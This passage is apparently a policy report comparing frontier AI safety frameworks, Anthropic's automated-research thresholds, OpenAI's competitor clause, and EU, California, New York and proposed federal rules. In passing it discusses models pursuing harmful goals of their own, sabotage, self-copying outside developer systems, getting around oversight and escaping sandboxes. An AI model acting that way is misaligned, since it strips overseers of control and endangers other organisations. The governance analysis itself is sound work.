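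Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, but the trust has no veto under the policy. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but does not judge whether the company's decisions were sound.

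### The threshold for automated research

The threshold for automating AI research has been the hardest to define. Until February 2026, Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. It published a sabotage risk report anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a more demanding one.

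Under the current wording, Anthropic meets the threshold in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
2. AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase.

Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. If developers normally gained a factor of nine each year from extra computing power and better algorithms combined, they would now have to gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

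In July, Anthropic narrowed the second case in version 3.4. It would not count the threshold as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, and other factors that slow progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in an official filing for investors that the company had met the threshold. Its explanation, quoted in Zinner's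 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), relies on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

Anthropic published a reason for each change, and its November decision was cautious in that the company did not wait for proof. But in February it could barely rule out having reached the older threshold. If it had kept that threshold, it might well have had to make its written case months before November.

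### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's current policy makes three promises that depend on what other companies do:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model that meets the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
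- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The two promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic also expects that it will often be unable to tell which case applies, because companies keep much of their security secret.

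Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

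These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards quietly, but they still allow large reductions. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still have stronger ones than the rival. The condition about overall risk may also be easiest to meet when the danger is greatest, because one more poorly guarded model adds less risk if criminals can already use another.

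That reasoning is much more persuasive for misuse than for containment. If a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, refusals by OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before. But a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents less able to break into other companies, so a developer has little reason to weaken its sandbox because a rival's is worse.

### How twelve companies' policies compare

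Other companies' policies leave at least as much to the companies' judgement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

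Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The table also shows a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by adopting the best practice found anywhere in the group.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

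Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying one another's best practices. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, a company can relax a safeguard and still call the remaining risk "acceptable".

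Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat from its commitments. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. They also reflect one view of good practice, since the criteria follow a framework developed by some of the same researchers. Even the highest scores for analysing risks are low, probably as much because the field is immature as because companies have made too little effort.

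### What the laws fix and what they leave open

Three laws now refer to these company policies. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
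|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Similar to California's |
| Left to the developer | Risk limits, and the choice of attackers to defend against above a minimum | Thresholds, safeguards and level of security | Similar to California's |
| Review of the framework | Every year, or sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate | Every year, with reasons for any important change published within 30 days | Similar to California's |
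| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU code goes furthest on security. Each developer must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The goal must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models. The code also treats a model that copies itself outside the developer's systems or sabotages work as an insider threat, and lists sandboxes among the defences. Developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose.

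SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles the risk that a model used internally might get around oversight, but it sets no minimum standard for either protection. A developer must tell EU regulators within five days if a serious security breach lets model weights out, whereas under SB 53 a theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury.

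New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature later agreed on a version closer to California's. The agreed version also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers.

A law that makes companies keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework under SB 53 is still legally unclear. The $1 million fine is also small. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for them.

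A company can also keep its legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could relax the policy without changing the document that the state enforces. Much will depend on how officials apply the law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

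### Proposals in Congress

Federal proposals became considerably stronger during 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. In July they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in force, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

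Two more proposals followed. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline that became the draft SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared all three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) on 4 December, when none had become law.

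| Proposal | Who tests models | Who sets the standard | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new federal regulator, through licensing | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Officials can block release and limit the growth of capabilities |

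All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would do the most for containment, because evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give them a financial reason to prevent escapes, even through weaknesses that no rule covers.

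Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months if it kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated. The White House's SI Force is moving faster and has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but a later administration could drop such a demand more easily than it could repeal a law.

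Companies that write their own rules are also trying to shape the federal ones. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. A month later, Amodei proposed a law with outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The second proposal is much stronger, but lawmakers who relied on Anthropic's advice would have received very different suggestions only weeks apart.

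*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the government, instead of developers, define how dangerous AI systems are, using a hazard scale modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.

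With such a scale, a company could not redefine a threshold just as its models approached it. The agencies would have to revise the scale often, though, and 11 years passed between the last two editions of the biosafety manual. Developers know the most about what their newest models can do, so the agencies would need access to unreleased models to set the levels well.

### Fixed requirements or a duty to keep up

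A fixed technical requirement is easy to check but goes out of date. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, developers could match a model trained at that threshold two years later with a ninth of the computing, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition each year, but only the legislature can adopt it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new law.

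A duty to keep up does not go out of date in the same way. The EU's security goal has to reflect expected capabilities, so a developer cannot defend an old sandbox by showing that it once met the standard. But to enforce the duty, a regulator has to show that the developer's judgement was inadequate, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Words such as "appropriate" make this harder. Stelling and colleagues found similar wording in most company policies, even for decisions as important as whether to pause.

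Legislators could write into law a few minimum requirements that are unlikely to become harmful, such as keeping records that agents cannot alter and reporting every escape. An agency could then maintain a list of known weaknesses and required protections, as CISA does for software flaws, and update it without a legislative vote. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also favours setting safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. The agency would need enough technical staff to keep the list current, and companies would need a way to challenge a requirement that made their systems less safe.

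The procedure could also make relaxing a rule harder than tightening it. A developer might be allowed to add a protection immediately, but have to wait 60 days and publish an outside reviewer's opinion before removing one. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4. It would have had to meet the older standard, delay the model or make the case for the change two months earlier. If the waiting period applied only to voluntary promises, companies might make fewer of them, so it would work best alongside minimum requirements that they cannot drop.
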